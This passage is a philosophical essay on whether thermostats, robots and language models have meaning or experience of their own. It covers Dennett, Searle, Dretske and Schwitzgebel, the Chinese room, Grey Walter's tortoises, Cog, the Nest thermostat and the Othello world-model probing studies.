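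Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality has to say the same of this robot, however clever it becomes. Dennett uses that claim to reach a conclusion about people:

1. The robot's states have only derived meaning, because engineers built it to serve somebody else's interests.
2. Natural selection shaped our bodies in a way that serves the survival of our genes, as the biologist Richard Dawkins argued.
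3. So our states have only derived meaning too.

If this is right, a shopping list in your head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper, and calling the meaning of a machine's states derived is no criticism of the machine. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett called a machine's intentionality artificial, "and none the worse for that".

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was astonished that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, since biologists don't dispute the facts behind it. But someone can accept the biology and still reject the argument. Dretske rejects its first step for any robot that learns. He wrote to Dennett that engineers could create an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. On this view, the robot would start with meanings its engineers had assigned and gain some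 of its own during its first years of service.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong. Dretske could admit that the line is vague, since a child learning the word "dog" also reaches a point where calling a cat a dog is clearly a mistake, even if no exact moment marks the change. Dennett's objection is harder to answer. If trial and error during one animal's life can give its states a function, then trial and error over millions of years should be able to do the same for states an animal has from birth.

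### Can natural selection lend meaning?

Searle rejects the comparison between natural selection and an engineer, because an engineer has purposes that can give a machine meaning and selection has none. In a passage from his 1992 book, reproduced in *John Searle on Naturalizing Content*, he writes that there is "nothing normative or teleological about Darwinian evolution", and that Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from it. On this view, causes without purposes can't set a standard by which a belief is right or wrong.

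Tracing meaning to an outside source also risks a regress. If the thermostat's states get their meaning from its owner, and the owner's states get theirs from something else, then that source must have got its meaning from somewhere too. The series has to end with something that doesn't get its meaning from anything else.

Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he quotes a nineteenth-century critic who protested that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks the theory's achievement is to explain how this is possible. He therefore ends the regress with selection itself, and says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of selection.

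This answer ends the regress but changes what "derived" means. The mark "20" on a thermostat's dial derives its meaning from people who already mean something by it. In Dennett's account, our thoughts derive their meaning from a process that understands nothing. If meaning can come from such a process, Searle can say that meaning first appears in minds, which is close to what he meant by calling it intrinsic. Dennett can reply that nothing then prevents it from appearing in a robot too. They still disagree about whether there is always a definite fact about what a thought means, and whether the causes that produce meaning in brains could also produce it in machines.

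Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, uses biology to challenge the comparison. When we say a computer gets its meaning from its programmer, we imply that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Dennett needs selection to explain our minds equally well. But the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, which her daughter inherits. Her brother lacks the trait and dies young. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and she would have it even if her uncle had survived. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

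Even if Neander is right, Nanay sees a further difficulty. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to open them. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, so it gives your heart a function only if yours is the same type of thing as theirs. A shared shape can't be what makes them the same type, since a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian and is not a foreleg. And if we define hearts as organs whose function is to pump blood, we assume the function we wanted to explain.

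Nanay's argument weakens the claim that selection designed us in the same sense that engineers design robots. He stresses that it doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. Anyone who wants to show that a machine's states have meaning of their own needs evidence about the machine, as Nanay says, and can't infer it from the theory of evolution.

### Hearts, spiders and cuckoos

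All three positions have consequences that their supporters might not want. Searle says that the heart has effects but no function beyond them, and that when we call pumping blood its function, we are picking out the effect we value. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objects that on this view an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. If one biologist said that the eagle's wings were for flying and another said they were for displaying feathers, neither would be closer to the truth.

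That is a little unfair to Searle, who allows that once we accept survival as good for an organism, we can discover which effects serve it. The biologist who mentioned flying would then be right. But Searle does give up the idea that a wing that can't fly has failed by any standard apart from ours.

Searle's views about unconscious states have a more awkward consequence. He claims, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Kriegel, that only a being that could have conscious intentional states could have any intentional states. Dennett applies this to a spider. Neurophysiologists might find one state of its nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is in the web, and others that seem to represent the best and second-best routes to it. On Searle's view, this description could be literally true only if spiders are capable of consciousness. Otherwise it is a figure of speech. Searle admits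 that he has no idea whether crabs or snails are conscious. Scientists could therefore have an excellent explanation of how the spider catches flies and still not know whether any of its states was about a fly.

Dretske's refusal to count instincts as beliefs has a similar drawback. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge, but on his account it believes nothing about them. He accepted this, and told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. He would have to say the same of an engineer's copy of the cuckoo, and of your robot on the day it leaves the workshop, even if the engineers had prepared it so well that it had almost nothing to learn.

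Dennett denies that there is always a fact about what somebody means. He adapts an example of Putnam's, in which a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call that glug too. Dennett says that nothing in their past or their present habits settles whether they were wrong or "glug" covers both gases, so there is no fact to know. It also follows that a person has no special authority over the meaning of her own thoughts.

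Many people find that hard to believe, but the example supports less than it may seem to. The tribe's word leaves open which gases it covers, but it is certainly not about goats. Many animals have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, almost the only thing in nature that looked like that was another animal facing you. The signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", and Dennett thinks it has no more precise meaning. Likewise, a thermostat's state could be about the room being cold even if no fact settles whether the room includes the cupboard.

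### What the meaning would have to explain

In 1994 Dennett was working with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a robot with human-sized eyes, arms and hands that was supposed to learn through a long infancy. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) said that Cog's builders wouldn't care whether it lacked intrinsic intentionality unless this affected what it could do, for example by making it blunder about or fail to learn.

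Dennett had made the same demand of Searle in their 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books. According to Dennett, Searle had conceded in conversation that a computer could in principle control everything a human body did. Whether the body had a mind would then depend on some further powers of the brain, and Dennett asked what effects these had. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed and still work on different principles, so identical behaviour doesn't prove that two systems are alike inside. But we can open the locomotives and find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, and Searle hasn't told us what to look for in a robot.

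Searle has suggested that consciousness evolved partly because it gives animals more flexibility and creativity. Dennett points out that flexible behaviour would then be some evidence of consciousness, even in a patient whose brain cells surgeons had replaced with chips. Searle could reply that other mechanisms might give a machine the same flexibility without consciousness. That would save his position, but it would make behaviour a poor guide to which machines have minds.

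A fairer test is whether a state's meaning explains anything that the wiring and the users' purposes do not. The coin machine fails this test. A coin's size and weight explain why the machine enters state Q, and the owner's wish to sell drinks explains why Q releases a can, so the meaning "this is a quarter" explains nothing further.

The survival robot might pass. Suppose that in 2250 it walks 300 miles to a valley because another robot reported a reservoir there, and the reservoir turns out to be dry. Water in the valley can't have drawn it there, and its engineers, who wanted it to protect you, had never heard of the valley. A complete description of its circuits would explain every step it took. But the robot would also have taken another road if a bridge had been down, and it would have turned back if a third robot had told it the reservoir was empty. On each of these possible journeys,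 the robot heads for the valley because it represents the valley as having water. If we leave that out, we can't explain why so many different movements would all have led to the same place.

Results like this would be good evidence that a machine's states had content that no user had given them. They wouldn't persuade Searle, who would say that the robot only behaves as if it had beliefs about the reservoir. But he would need a reason to say this of the robot and not of a person who made the same journey, and his main reason is that the person is conscious. Someone who thinks belief doesn't require consciousness needn't accept that reason.

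We could apply the same kind of test to the thermostat in the empty house. Suppose its metal strip jams in January. A device that could learn new cues might still keep the living room near 20 °C, using connections that nobody had planned and nobody was left to want. That would give us a reason to say that its states were about the room. If an ordinary thermostat's strip jammed, the furnace would stay on or off, and that would be a mistake only because of the vanished people's purposes.

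## Whether the step from a simple device to a complex one is valid

Someone could accept all this about the learning thermostat and still feel that it is only a more complex thermostat. Callahan makes this point with a joke in *Does a Thermostat Think?*, imagining a householder who insists, "Your thermostat doesn't think, but mine does: I've four-zone heating!" He compares this to saying that a forklift that lifts one ton knows very little about lifting, while one that lifts four tons has deep thoughts on the matter. He thinks people make the same mistake when they say circuits that add numbers don't think but circuits that play chess well obviously do.

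The reasoning behind the joke goes like this:

1. A thermostat does not think.
2. Adding one sensor, or one step of computing, never turns something that doesn't think into something that does.
3. So no number of such additions turns a thermostat into something that thinks.

The second premise is easy to accept, since nobody expects adding a humidity sensor to make a device think. People can accept it because each addition is so small, because none of the added parts can think, or because they are all the wrong kind of part to produce thought. These reasons differ a good deal in strength.

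### One grain at a time

If the premise rests on how small each addition is, the argument has the same form as the sorites, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap. Adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. So two grains aren't a heap, and after 999,999 steps we have to say that a million grains piled on a table aren't a heap either.

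The same reasoning works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Likewise, if a person thinks, and losing one nerve cell never stops a thinker from thinking, then a person who had lost all of their roughly 86 billion nerve cells would still think. This reasoning can't be trusted in either direction, because it leads to contradictory conclusions.

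Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong. Some say that an exact number of grains makes a heap, although nobody can find out what it is. Others say that "heap" has many acceptable precise meanings. If we may put the cut-off anywhere from 20 to 2,000 grains, one grain makes the difference wherever we put it. It is therefore false that no grain ever does, even though we can't say which one does. Still others allow a statement to be partly true. If "this is a heap" becomes truer by a thousandth with each grain, every step of the argument is almost sound, but a thousand steps lead from complete truth to complete falsehood.

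On all three accounts, the premise about single grains is not strictly true, even if an exception is hard to find. The premise about single sensors could fail in the same way, so a defender of the essence view needs another reason to believe it.

### No magic moment

The same test applies to the degree view. Dennett said that there is no magic moment at which the enriched thermostat begins to represent the world. It doesn't follow that the plain thermostat believes anything, because a vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, but a man with no hair is definitely bald.

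We can't conclude from a gradual series that thermostats have beliefs unless we know that belief is like mass. A grain of sand has some mass, though less than a heap has, but it isn't a small heap. If belief is like mass, the thermostat may have a little of it, and if belief is like being a heap, the thermostat may have none. In either case, no single step in the series would mark the start of belief.

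Dennett and McCarthy have separate reasons for ascribing beliefs to thermostats, mainly that doing so helps people explain and predict what the devices do. Those reasons have to support the claim by themselves. The vague boundary doesn't help Searle either, since it doesn't show that a thermostat clearly lacks beliefs.

### Borderline experience

Many people who accept a blurred boundary for belief reject one for experience. A child can half believe in Father Christmas, but it seems that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a snail, since even faint experience is experience. If experience has no borderline cases, a gradual series from thermostats to people must either contain a sudden jump or include experience at every point.

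Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line divides conscious things from the rest, or some things are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. He argues for the last, because most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, and give no reason to choose one exact amount as the threshold.

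A believer in a sharp line might compare the sudden appearance of experience to water freezing. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that you can cut it into blocks or rest a coin on it. Schwitzgebel finds no such cluster of changes at any point in the range of animals, and doesn't find one every time somebody falls asleep or wakes. If experience switched on while almost nothing else changed, it would seem to make hardly any difference to what an animal does.

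The line between having experience and having none could also be sharp if the first experience were tiny, as having one penny is different from having no money. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View and objects that no animal seems to have so little experience. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has visual experience, it presumably sees more than one grey dot. Ants and snails can also sense more than the minimum. Chalmers followed this reasoning down to the thermostat, which distinguishes little more than "too cold" from "okay". Someone who stops at a more complex creature has to believe that it senses a great deal but experiences almost nothing.

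The philosopher Michael Tye once held that consciousness is vague, as Schwitzgebel recalled in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In a book published that year, Tye argued that it is sharp. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye proposes that even the basic particles of physics have a bare form of consciousness without content. A whole made of such particles is conscious only if they are arranged into representations that are ready to guide action and deliberation. Rocks and trees have no such representations, so they have no experiences as wholes. Whether a thermostat has experiences would presumably depend on whether the bend of its strip counts as such a representation.

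The reviewer objects that Tye hasn't escaped the problem. Tye admits that it can be vague whether parts are arranged in the required way. It would then be just as arbitrary for one borderline arrangement to be conscious and the next not to be.

Tye's main reason for thinking that consciousness is sharp is that we can't imagine a borderline case. Schwitzgebel replies that this demand is impossible to meet, because we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. If you looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people, you wouldn't see anyone who was borderline bald, even if such people were there. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a comparison with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that a thing either has a vital force or lacks one. Biologists no longer believe in vital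 forces, and we now readily call viruses borderline cases of life.

These replies make a vague boundary believable but don't show where it lies. Thermostats could have no experience at all, as Schwitzgebel supposes of sea sponges when he illustrates the view. Machines might also be borderline in ways that animals are not. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes but not others. An enriched thermostat might use what its eye detects to control the boiler but not to decide how much fuel to buy. If experience depends on sharing information widely, a device with many such partial connections could be a borderline case.

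### Parts and wholes

Another reason to accept the second premise is that no sensor or circuit can think, so it may seem that a device built only from them can't think either.

People often read Leibniz's mill this way, because the visitor to the enlarged machine finds only moving parts and no perception. In *The Principles of Philosophy, or the Monadology* (1714), Leibniz enlarges the machine while "keeping the same proportions", so its new size doesn't change how it works.

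Suppose the same visitor walked around inside a giant thermostat. She would see a curled metal strip, a contact and a wire leading to the furnace. None of these alone keeps the house at 20 °C, but she would be wrong to conclude that nothing in the house controls the temperature, because the strip, the furnace and the air control it together. She could find this out by watching how each affects the next over an evening.

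Donald Walter, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the thermostat to parody Searle in a commentary on his 1980 article. Searle had called it absurd to think that a man and some water pipes could together understand Chinese when neither did so alone. Walter answered that neither a thermostat's metal strip nor the furnace keeps the temperature within limits by itself, so by the same reasoning it should be absurd to think that together they do. He added that neither Searle's retinas nor his optic nerves see, and the visual part of his brain wouldn't see if it were disconnected from the rest, so the same reasoning would imply that Searle can't see.

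Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. A thermostat whose parts are all metal is itself metal, but one whose parts each weigh less than 50 grams may weigh much more than that. To conclude that a complex device can't think because its parts can't, we need a reason to believe that the inability to think carries over as being metal does. The brain suggests that it doesn't. Churchland and Churchland (1990) observe in *Could a Machine Think?* that no neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

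Leibniz may not have made this mistake. *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think* (2019) argues that his case depends on the idea that perception is active and matter is passive. No arrangement of passive things would then produce a perception, whatever a visitor saw inside the mill. Walter's parody doesn't apply to this version of the argument. The parody also leaves unaddressed an important difference between the two machines, which is that we can explain exactly how a strip and a furnace keep a room warm, but nobody can yet explain in the same way how moving parts produce a perception.

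### When more of the same produces something new

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives an example in which adding more of the same material changes what happens. He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, so that an idea put into it produces a brief response and then dies away. He compared such a machine to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, that is below its critical size. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that fades, but if the pile is made large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

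We can see why from a simple calculation. Suppose that each neutron leads on average to k new ones before it escapes or the material absorbs it. If k is less than 1, the total number of neutrons that follow from one, counting the first, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. But if k is 1.01, the sum never settles down. After a thousand rounds, the latest round alone contains about 21,000 neutrons. Enlarging a pile raises k because a smaller share of the neutrons reach the surface and escape. The material added at the end is just like the material at the start.

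Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few, he thought, respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do so too, and admitted that he didn't intend the comparison as a convincing argument.

Another example is a network of a million thermostats, in which randomly chosen pairs are joined by wires that carry signals in both directions. Two thermostats are in the same cluster if a signal can get from one to the other. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out how the largest cluster in such a network grows as wires are added.

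Let c be the average number of wires attached to each thermostat, and S the share of all the thermostats that belong to the largest cluster. A thermostat is outside that cluster if none of its wires leads into it. For wires placed at random in a very large network, the chance of this is e^(−cS), so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so the largest cluster holds a negligible share of the whole. When c is above 1, a second solution appears and grows quickly as c increases.

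| Average wires per thermostat | Wires in total | Share of thermostats in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | negligible (a few dozen thermostats) |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 80% |

The wires are all alike, and attaching one rarely makes a noticeable difference. But with 250,000 wires a signal can reach a few dozen thermostats at most, while with a million it can usually reach most of them.

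So a great many parts can produce a new property even if adding one more never seems to. But these examples show only that thought *could* arise in this way. We can calculate from the behaviour of neutrons why a chain reaction runs away in a large pile, and we can prove that enough random wires will connect most of a network. Nobody has a similar calculation for thought or experience. Most things also don't change in this way as they grow. Adding lead bricks to a pile, for example, only makes it bigger. Someone who expects a larger machine to think has to explain what quantity passes a threshold and why passing it amounts to thinking. A sudden gain in ability, such as researchers have reported in language models, wouldn't explain the second.

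Both examples also depend on how the parts affect one another. The same uranium spread across a field would never start a runaway chain reaction, and a million thermostats with no wires between them would form no cluster larger than a single thermostat. Complexity of amount made a difference in these cases because it changed the complexity of organisation.

### Additions of the wrong kind

Sometimes it is exactly true that a single step preserves a property, and then any number of steps preserves it too. If you start with 2 and keep adding even numbers, the total will still be even after a million additions, because adding an even number to an even number never gives an odd one. We can rely on this because we can prove it from the definition of an even number, without appealing to how small the additions are.

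A defender of the essence view can give the argument about thermostats the same strength by stating it in terms of kinds:

1. Thinking requires a certain property.
2. A thermostat lacks that property.
3. Sensors and computing steps can't supply the property, however many there are and however they are connected.
4. So a thermostat with only such additions does not think.

This argument is valid. It avoids the mistakes about heaps and parts because its third premise covers all the additions together. But that premise now contains nearly everything the argument was supposed to establish.

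Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, uses an analogy with American football. He says that a computer "doesn't even get started" toward the goal, rather than getting as far as the 40-yard line, because it is playing a different game.

Callahan's joke works because we accept the third premise for heating zones. Four-zone heating amounts to four thermostats side by side, none of which need affect the others. We also accept the premise for forklifts, because lifting has nothing to do with thinking. Chess is different, since people have to think to play it well. Callahan is right that good play doesn't by itself settle whether a computer thinks, but we can't dismiss it as evidence of thinking as easily as we dismiss lifting four tons.

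### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged Searle's reason for accepting such a premise. In the same issue of *Scientific American* as his 1990 article, they imagined someone using an argument like his against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| | Searle's argument | The argument against Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
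| Premise 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Form is not enough for content | Forces are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

To support the third premise, Maxwell's critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light, but the room is pitch-black.

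Maxwell's theory was right, and the room does contain waves of the same kind as light. The man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light has waves less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. But in the 1860s people would have laughed at Maxwell for calling the room luminous. He could only have insisted that his critic was assuming, in the third premise, what needed to be proved, that the dark room proved nothing, and that further research would have to settle the matter.

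Churchland and Churchland didn't think the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they objected that Searle couldn't infer from how the room strikes us that no manipulation of symbols could ever amount to understanding. They also doubted that conventional programs would produce a thinking machine, but they based this on how the programs performed. Such programs were far slower than brains at recognising objects, for example, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands had more hope for machines that process many signals at once, as brains do.

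Searle replies that the two cases aren't alike. Physicists explained light by describing what electromagnetic waves cause, but a symbol has no physical powers just by being a symbol, so research won't uncover hidden powers in 0s and 1s. He adds that a purely formal program has no physical effects to compare with those of magnets. The Churchlands' comparison works if they are talking about the computer that runs the program, but strong AI says that the computer's physical details don't matter.

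He also regards the third premise as a truth of logic. He imagines getting bored in the Chinese room and treating the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while somebody looking through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes either interpretation correct, so he concludes that they have no meaning of their own.

The dilemma leaves out what many defenders of AI have in mind, which is the pattern of causes and effects that a computer goes through when it runs a program. That pattern is physical, but machines made of different materials can share it, just as a metal strip and a chip can both regulate a furnace. In his 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Dennett had pointed out that a running program can control an oil refinery, not merely simulate controlling it. Searle could reply that controlling a refinery isn't understanding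 one, which may be true but isn't a truth of logic. The chess example is also a weaker objection in the case of a machine that controls something, because interpreting its states as chess moves wouldn't explain why valves open when the pressure rises.

The Churchlands' comparison has its own weakness. Physicists could measure the speed of light and of electromagnetic waves, and test whether both reflect and bend in the same ways. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure understanding, so it is less clear what research would settle the question.

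### Does the Chinese room hide its complexity?

Dennett wrote in 1991 that if complexity didn't matter, there would be a much shorter argument against strong AI. We could hold up a pocket calculator, observe that it doesn't understand Chinese, add that any computer is only a giant calculator, and conclude that no computer could understand Chinese. The thermostat argument has the same form. Few people would find the calculator version convincing, and Dennett thought the Chinese room seems better only because people picture a man with a few cards, when a program that could converse on any subject would be enormously complicated.

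Dennett had made a similar complaint in 1982 about Searle's description of the system as a man and "bits of paper". He suggested that a man together with the Library of Congress and all its staff sounds much more like something that could have powers the man lacks.

Searle answered that he had always meant a very large number of bits of paper. He denied that he was arguing from parts to wholes, since he accepts that water is liquid although no single molecule is. He objected that even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have no way to attach meanings to its symbols.

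The size of the system came up again in 1990, when Searle described a gymnasium full of people who speak only English and pass signals to one another as nerve cells do. He said that neither the people in this "Chinese gym" nor the gym itself would understand Chinese. Churchland and Churchland calculated how many people a proper version would need. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, so a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection would come to about 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 earths. They thought that if anyone assembled such a system and modelled every pathway on a human brain, we should expect it to think, though they didn't claim to know that it would.

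Searle concedes that a big enough gym might have mental features because of its size and complexity, but says these would have nothing to do with computation. One man working through the same calculations in sequence would get the same answers and still not understand Chinese. So Searle doesn't deny that a huge number of additions could produce a mind, as long as they do more than compute.

Searle later asked why Dennett wouldn't say which of Searle's three premises he rejected, a challenge Dennett quotes with some exasperation in The New York Review of Books. The charge about complexity is best understood as a criticism of the evidence for the third premise. That evidence is our judgment that nothing in the room understands. We can trust such a judgment about a plain thermostat because we can follow everything it does, but we can't follow what 10¹⁴ people are doing, so our failure to find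 any understanding among them is poor evidence that there isn't any. It isn't evidence that there is some, either. For that, we would need to know what the people's signals were doing that a thermostat's single bit does not.

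## What machines with more sensors and computing power have shown

Researchers can examine the inner workings of machines that engineers have built, whereas nobody can assemble 10¹⁴ people to see what their signals do. Since the late 1940s, engineers have given simple devices light and touch sensors, arms, the ability to learn and a great deal of computing power.

### Two valves and a photocell

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built his first two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, according to *The Grey Walter Online Archive*. He knew he couldn't build a model with as many parts as a brain, so he asked whether complicated behaviour might depend less on the number of parts than on how richly they are connected. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reports Walter's estimate that 1,000 parts could be connected in about 10³⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰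 ways. We get roughly this number if each part either does or doesn't drive every part, including itself. That makes a million yes-or-no choices, which can be made in 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹˒⁰³⁰, ways.

The tortoises had few parts. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba's Ancestor* lists a photocell, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes, which amplify electrical signals. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it, and the photocell turned with the wheel so it always faced the direction of travel.

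| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light bright enough | half speed | full speed | wanders in loops |
| Moderate light | full speed | off | heads for the light |
| Very bright light | full speed | half speed | veers away |
| Shell touches something | half and full speed by turns | full and half speed by turns | butts, turns and recoils |

The touch sensor added only one contact, but it changed what the tortoise's existing parts did. When something pushed the shell, the contact connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. The two valves then stopped amplifying the signal from the photocell and switched each other on and off about once a second, so the tortoise couldn't respond to light until it got clear. A tenth switch on a thermostat, by contrast, only adds a condition for running the furnace. The tortoise's circuit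 supports Walter's guess about connections, at least as far as behaviour goes.

Walter compared the way his robot tortoise approached a light to the way a thermostat works, since both use negative feedback. When he put a tortoise in front of two equally bright lights, it did not get stuck between them. Its turning photocell picked up one light before the other, so it went to that one first and later moved on to the other. Walter concluded that choosing in this sense requires no mysterious power.

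Other descriptions went further than the circuit could justify. A newspaper credited the tortoises with hunger and memory. Walter wrote that a tortoise facing a mirror flickered and jigged in a way that a biologist might take for self-recognition in an animal. Its headlamp went off when the photocell detected the reflection, and came on again when the reflection disappeared. Holland doubts that a surviving photograph shows this behaviour. Walter had put a candle on Elsie's back to trace her path, and the candle was much brighter than the headlamp. Elsie may have repeatedly driven towards the candle's reflection, bumped into the mirror and backed off.

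Walter's tortoises couldn't learn unless he added a separate device. Without it, by Dretske's test, their states were not about lamps, just as the states of a thermostat's metal strip are not about the room.

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg took Walter's idea further with imaginary machines. Each machine in one group has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the same side or the opposite side, and light can make the motor run faster or slower.

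| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | What the vehicle does near a lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| same side | faster | turns away and speeds off | a coward |
| crossed | faster | turns towards the lamp and rams it | aggressive |
| same side | slower | turns towards the lamp and stops | loves it |
| crossed | slower | lingers, then turns away | an explorer |

The four vehicles have the same number of parts, so complexity of amount can't explain why they behave so differently. Braitenberg also observed that it is easier to invent such a machine than to work out from its behaviour how it works, and that people who try to work it out usually imagine something too complicated. His vehicles give anyone using the intentional stance a reason for caution, because "it hates the lamp" and "the wires don't cross" both predict the first vehicle's behaviour quite well.

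### A robot with an infancy

Cog, the robot Dennett worked on in the 1990s, was much closer to his enriched thermostat. Dennett described plans for it to learn hand-eye coordination, then everyday physics and some everyday psychology, by operating among objects that could help or harm it. It was to have sensors for "touch" and "pain". He and his colleagues hoped it would eventually talk about its own life.

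Cog learned to point at things its cameras detected. In the early 2000s, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it push objects with its arm so it could find their edges by detecting which part of the image moved. A third camera wouldn't have given it that information as directly, because an object and the table under it may look alike until one of them moves. But Cog never talked about its life, and the project ended.

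Its failure to get that far counts against the idea that attaching enough senses to a body will produce a mind. The failure doesn't support the essence view, though, because the engineers may just have had too little computing power or the wrong learning methods.

### A thermostat from a shop

Google's Nest Learning Thermostat, sold since 2011, has sensors for temperature, humidity, light and the presence of people. According to Google's help pages, it builds a heating schedule from the temperatures people choose at different times. It also learns how long the house takes to warm up, so it can start the furnace early enough. Some versions correct the temperature reading when the sun shines on the thermostat, the simple form of constancy discussed in connection with Burge.

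McCarthy had forecast that a fancier controller would appear between 1993 and 2003. The Nest can detect a person but doesn't identify them, and it learns a schedule for the household rather than each person's preferred climate. It has no formula for social rank. Saying that it has learned the wrong schedule can therefore be a useful explanation of a cold room, but saying that it has mistaken you for Grandpa can't. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* adds that a controller with a stuck valve ought to complain. Google's thermostats can now do something like this by sending a warning when the heating seems to be working badly.

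The schedule mostly changes the thermostat's target, so if we use mental terms, it acquires new desires rather than new beliefs. Its estimate of how long a room takes to warm up is a better candidate for a belief. Suppose it has learned that the living room takes 50 minutes to warm from 17 to 20 °C, and then a builder insulates the attic. The next morning the room reaches 20 °C after 30 minutes. The thermostat can detect the error from its own measurements and correct the estimate.

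This is closer to misrepresentation by the system's own standard than anything in a plain thermostat. But the engineers chose in advance what the estimate would be about and how the device would correct it. The device doesn't find new signs of cold, as the imagined learning thermostat did with the wind in the chimney.

### A board that the program never saw

The main test of added computing power is large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Critics have long suspected that they learn only which words tend to follow which. This is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody can list all the facts a sentence might depend on, so researchers trained a small model on a board game, where the facts are simple.

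In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 20 million games, each written as a list of random legal moves such as "C4". They gave it no information about the board, the discs or the rules. The model received C4 as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that it lay below B4.

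On games that the model hadn't seen, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To find out whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. So the model isn't a lookup table like Block's machine, which has no answer to an opening that its programmers left out.

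The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so most of the best probe's success came from what the model had learned.

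The model's activity might carry information about the board without affecting the moves it predicts. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output changed from a white disc to a black one. The model then tended to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves.

A simpler kind of probe, which adds up weighted signals, had failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained that this was because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Simple probes trained on that distinction worked too, and simple arithmetic on the model's internal activity was enough to steer its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated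 the work with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

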